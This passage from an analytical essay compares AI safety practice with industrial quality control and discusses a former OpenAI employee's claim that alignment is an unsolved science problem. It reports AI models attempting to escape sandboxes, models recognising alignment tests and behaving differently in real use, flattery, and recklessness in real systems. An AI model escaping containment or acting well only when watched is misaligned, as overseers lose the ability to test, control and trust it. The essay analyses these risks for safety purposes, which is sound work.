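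Robinson's second change goes beyond process. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which Mowshowitz quotes, he said that alignment was a science problem, not an engineering one. The difficulty, he said, was that "we don't know how", not a lack of resources or effort. Robinson had little reason to offer this as an excuse, because he had just resigned and was publicly criticising his former employer for carelessness.

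Robinson's case is strongest for systems that people can no longer contain. Developers now keep a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to other computers. He argued on NPR that if a model became better at getting out than people were at keeping it in, safety would depend on the model behaving well when nobody was watching, and nobody knows how to ensure that. OpenAI had said much the same about superintelligent systems when it announced Superalignment.

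Mowshowitz agrees that the science is missing but thinks Robinson underestimates what that means for process. He calls the safety culture Robinson wants a great improvement but says it "will not cut it" for superintelligence, because it is what companies needed six months ago. He makes a related complaint about Anthropic, saying that much of its staff believes all the problems are ordinary and that the company will manage because its "operational excellence" is better than its rivals'.

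The complaint about Anthropic rests on his private conversations, which outsiders can't check. His description of Robinson also seems slightly unfair. He says Robinson is not very worried about existential risk, but Robinson told NPR that he worried most about losing control of an AI system, though he thought this was still some way off. The two disagree more about how soon the gaps will matter than about what is missing.

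If alignment is a science problem, that is a reason to fund research and allow time for it, though nobody can promise what the research will find. Scientists need to run experiments, which require computing power, as the Superalignment team found.

Chen and colleagues' results also count against the broadest version of Robinson's claim. Researchers know how to reduce several common alignment failures, at least in small models and on tests. They don't know how to find faults that nobody has thought to test for, or how to be sure that a model that behaves well in tests will continue to do so afterwards. The writer at Talking Points Memo suspects that alignment is poorly defined or even impossible, because "human values" are so hard to specify. That may be true of human values in general, but a rule against breaking into other companies' computers is clear enough.

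### Where the comparison with factories and software breaks down

Evidence from car plants, refineries and older software supports removing the causes of defects rather than only checking for defects. At NUMMI, a team could trace a leaking door to its cause, and OpenSSL's programmers could stop the Heartbleed attack by adding one missing check to the code.

A trained behaviour has no single faulty part. It comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and changing them to correct one behaviour can affect others. Anthropic, for example, could not trace Claude's biased reasoning to a single cause. A developer can still reduce such a fault through more training, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, without knowing its cause. But the evidence of success is a lower rate of bad behaviour on tests, which is weaker than an explanation of why the fault can't recur.

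Tests are also less reliable for AI models than for machine parts. A weak weld is as weak during an inspection as on the road. In Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Robinson warns that the latest models may recognise an alignment test, behave well to get a good score and act differently in real use. Five independent tests that each catch 60% of faults would together miss about 1% of them, but they would miss every fault that appears only when the model is not being tested.

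Some Volkswagen diesel cars also behaved differently when tested, because their software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, and investigators could discover it by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model may behave differently under test without anyone having intended it, and a developer can't safely leave a dangerous model unsupervised to see what it does.

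Training a model against a test can raise its score without removing the fault. This happened when Chen and colleagues' agents trained models to do well on just one test, and the improvement did not carry over to others. Managers at Texas City were also misled by a measure, because the injury rate improved while leaks increased. The difference is that training changes the model itself in whatever way raises its score, so a developer who keeps training against a good test may make that test unreliable.

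Hidden tests help only until the developer uses them to make choices. Chen and colleagues used their hidden test to decide which methods to try on larger models, so they relied on the simulated conversations to judge the chosen methods. To keep hidden tests useful, a company has to keep some of them away from the people training the model, which is a process change and costs little.

Finally, each new model changes what the process has to handle. Shewhart's control charts need many results from a process that stays roughly the same. AI companies may now have enough results, since Asianet Newsable says that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to escape sandboxes. But a baseline from one model may be of little use for judging the next. Even at NUMMI, which kept the same production system, reported problems rose by about a quarter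 when the plant introduced a new car.

Fixes may not last either. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they note that developers have to revise tests as models become more capable. An AI company that corrects a fault in one model therefore has to check for it again in the next, and also look for new faults.

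### Which AI failures an ordinary process can fix

Many of the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in networks, contracts and decisions, where these difficulties matter much less.

| Failure | Where the cause lay | How far ordinary methods can help |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection in Anthropic's tests | A misunderstanding with a contractor | Almost entirely, by checking every connection first |
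| OpenAI's decision to let a test continue on 27 June | Advice from staff on call | Almost entirely, if the rules are clear and staff feel able to use them |
| OpenAI's approval of the flattering update | Managers' preference for user ratings over testers' doubts | Almost entirely, by letting testers' doubts block a release |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Several training signals acting together | Partly, because developers can measure it |
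| Agents' escapes from closed systems | Security flaws, and the agents' skill at finding them | Partly, because the skill grows with each model |
| Claude's recklessness in real systems | Training, with no single source found | Least, because good results in tests may not carry over |

The ignored alerts are most like the older cases because a person received a warning and had to decide what to do, as on the line at NUMMI or in the control room at Texas City. OpenAI can rehearse that decision, count how often staff stop a run, and ask them why when they don't. None of this requires understanding how a model works, so missing knowledge is not a good reason to skip it.

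Isolation failures are harder to classify. Engineers can close the open connections they find and attack a sandbox to look for others, but the models will attack it too. Asianet Newsable reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, 100 independent runs would include at least one attempt about 78% of the time, and a company like Anthropic runs far more than 100.

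The isolation therefore has to withstand regular attempts by a system that may be better at finding flaws than the people who built it. For now, engineers can improve their chances by using AI to find the flaws first, as OpenAI did during its pause. If Robinson is right that models could become better at escaping than people are at containing them, good engineering alone will no longer keep them isolated. Whether an escape causes harm will then depend on the model's own behaviour, the part developers understand least.
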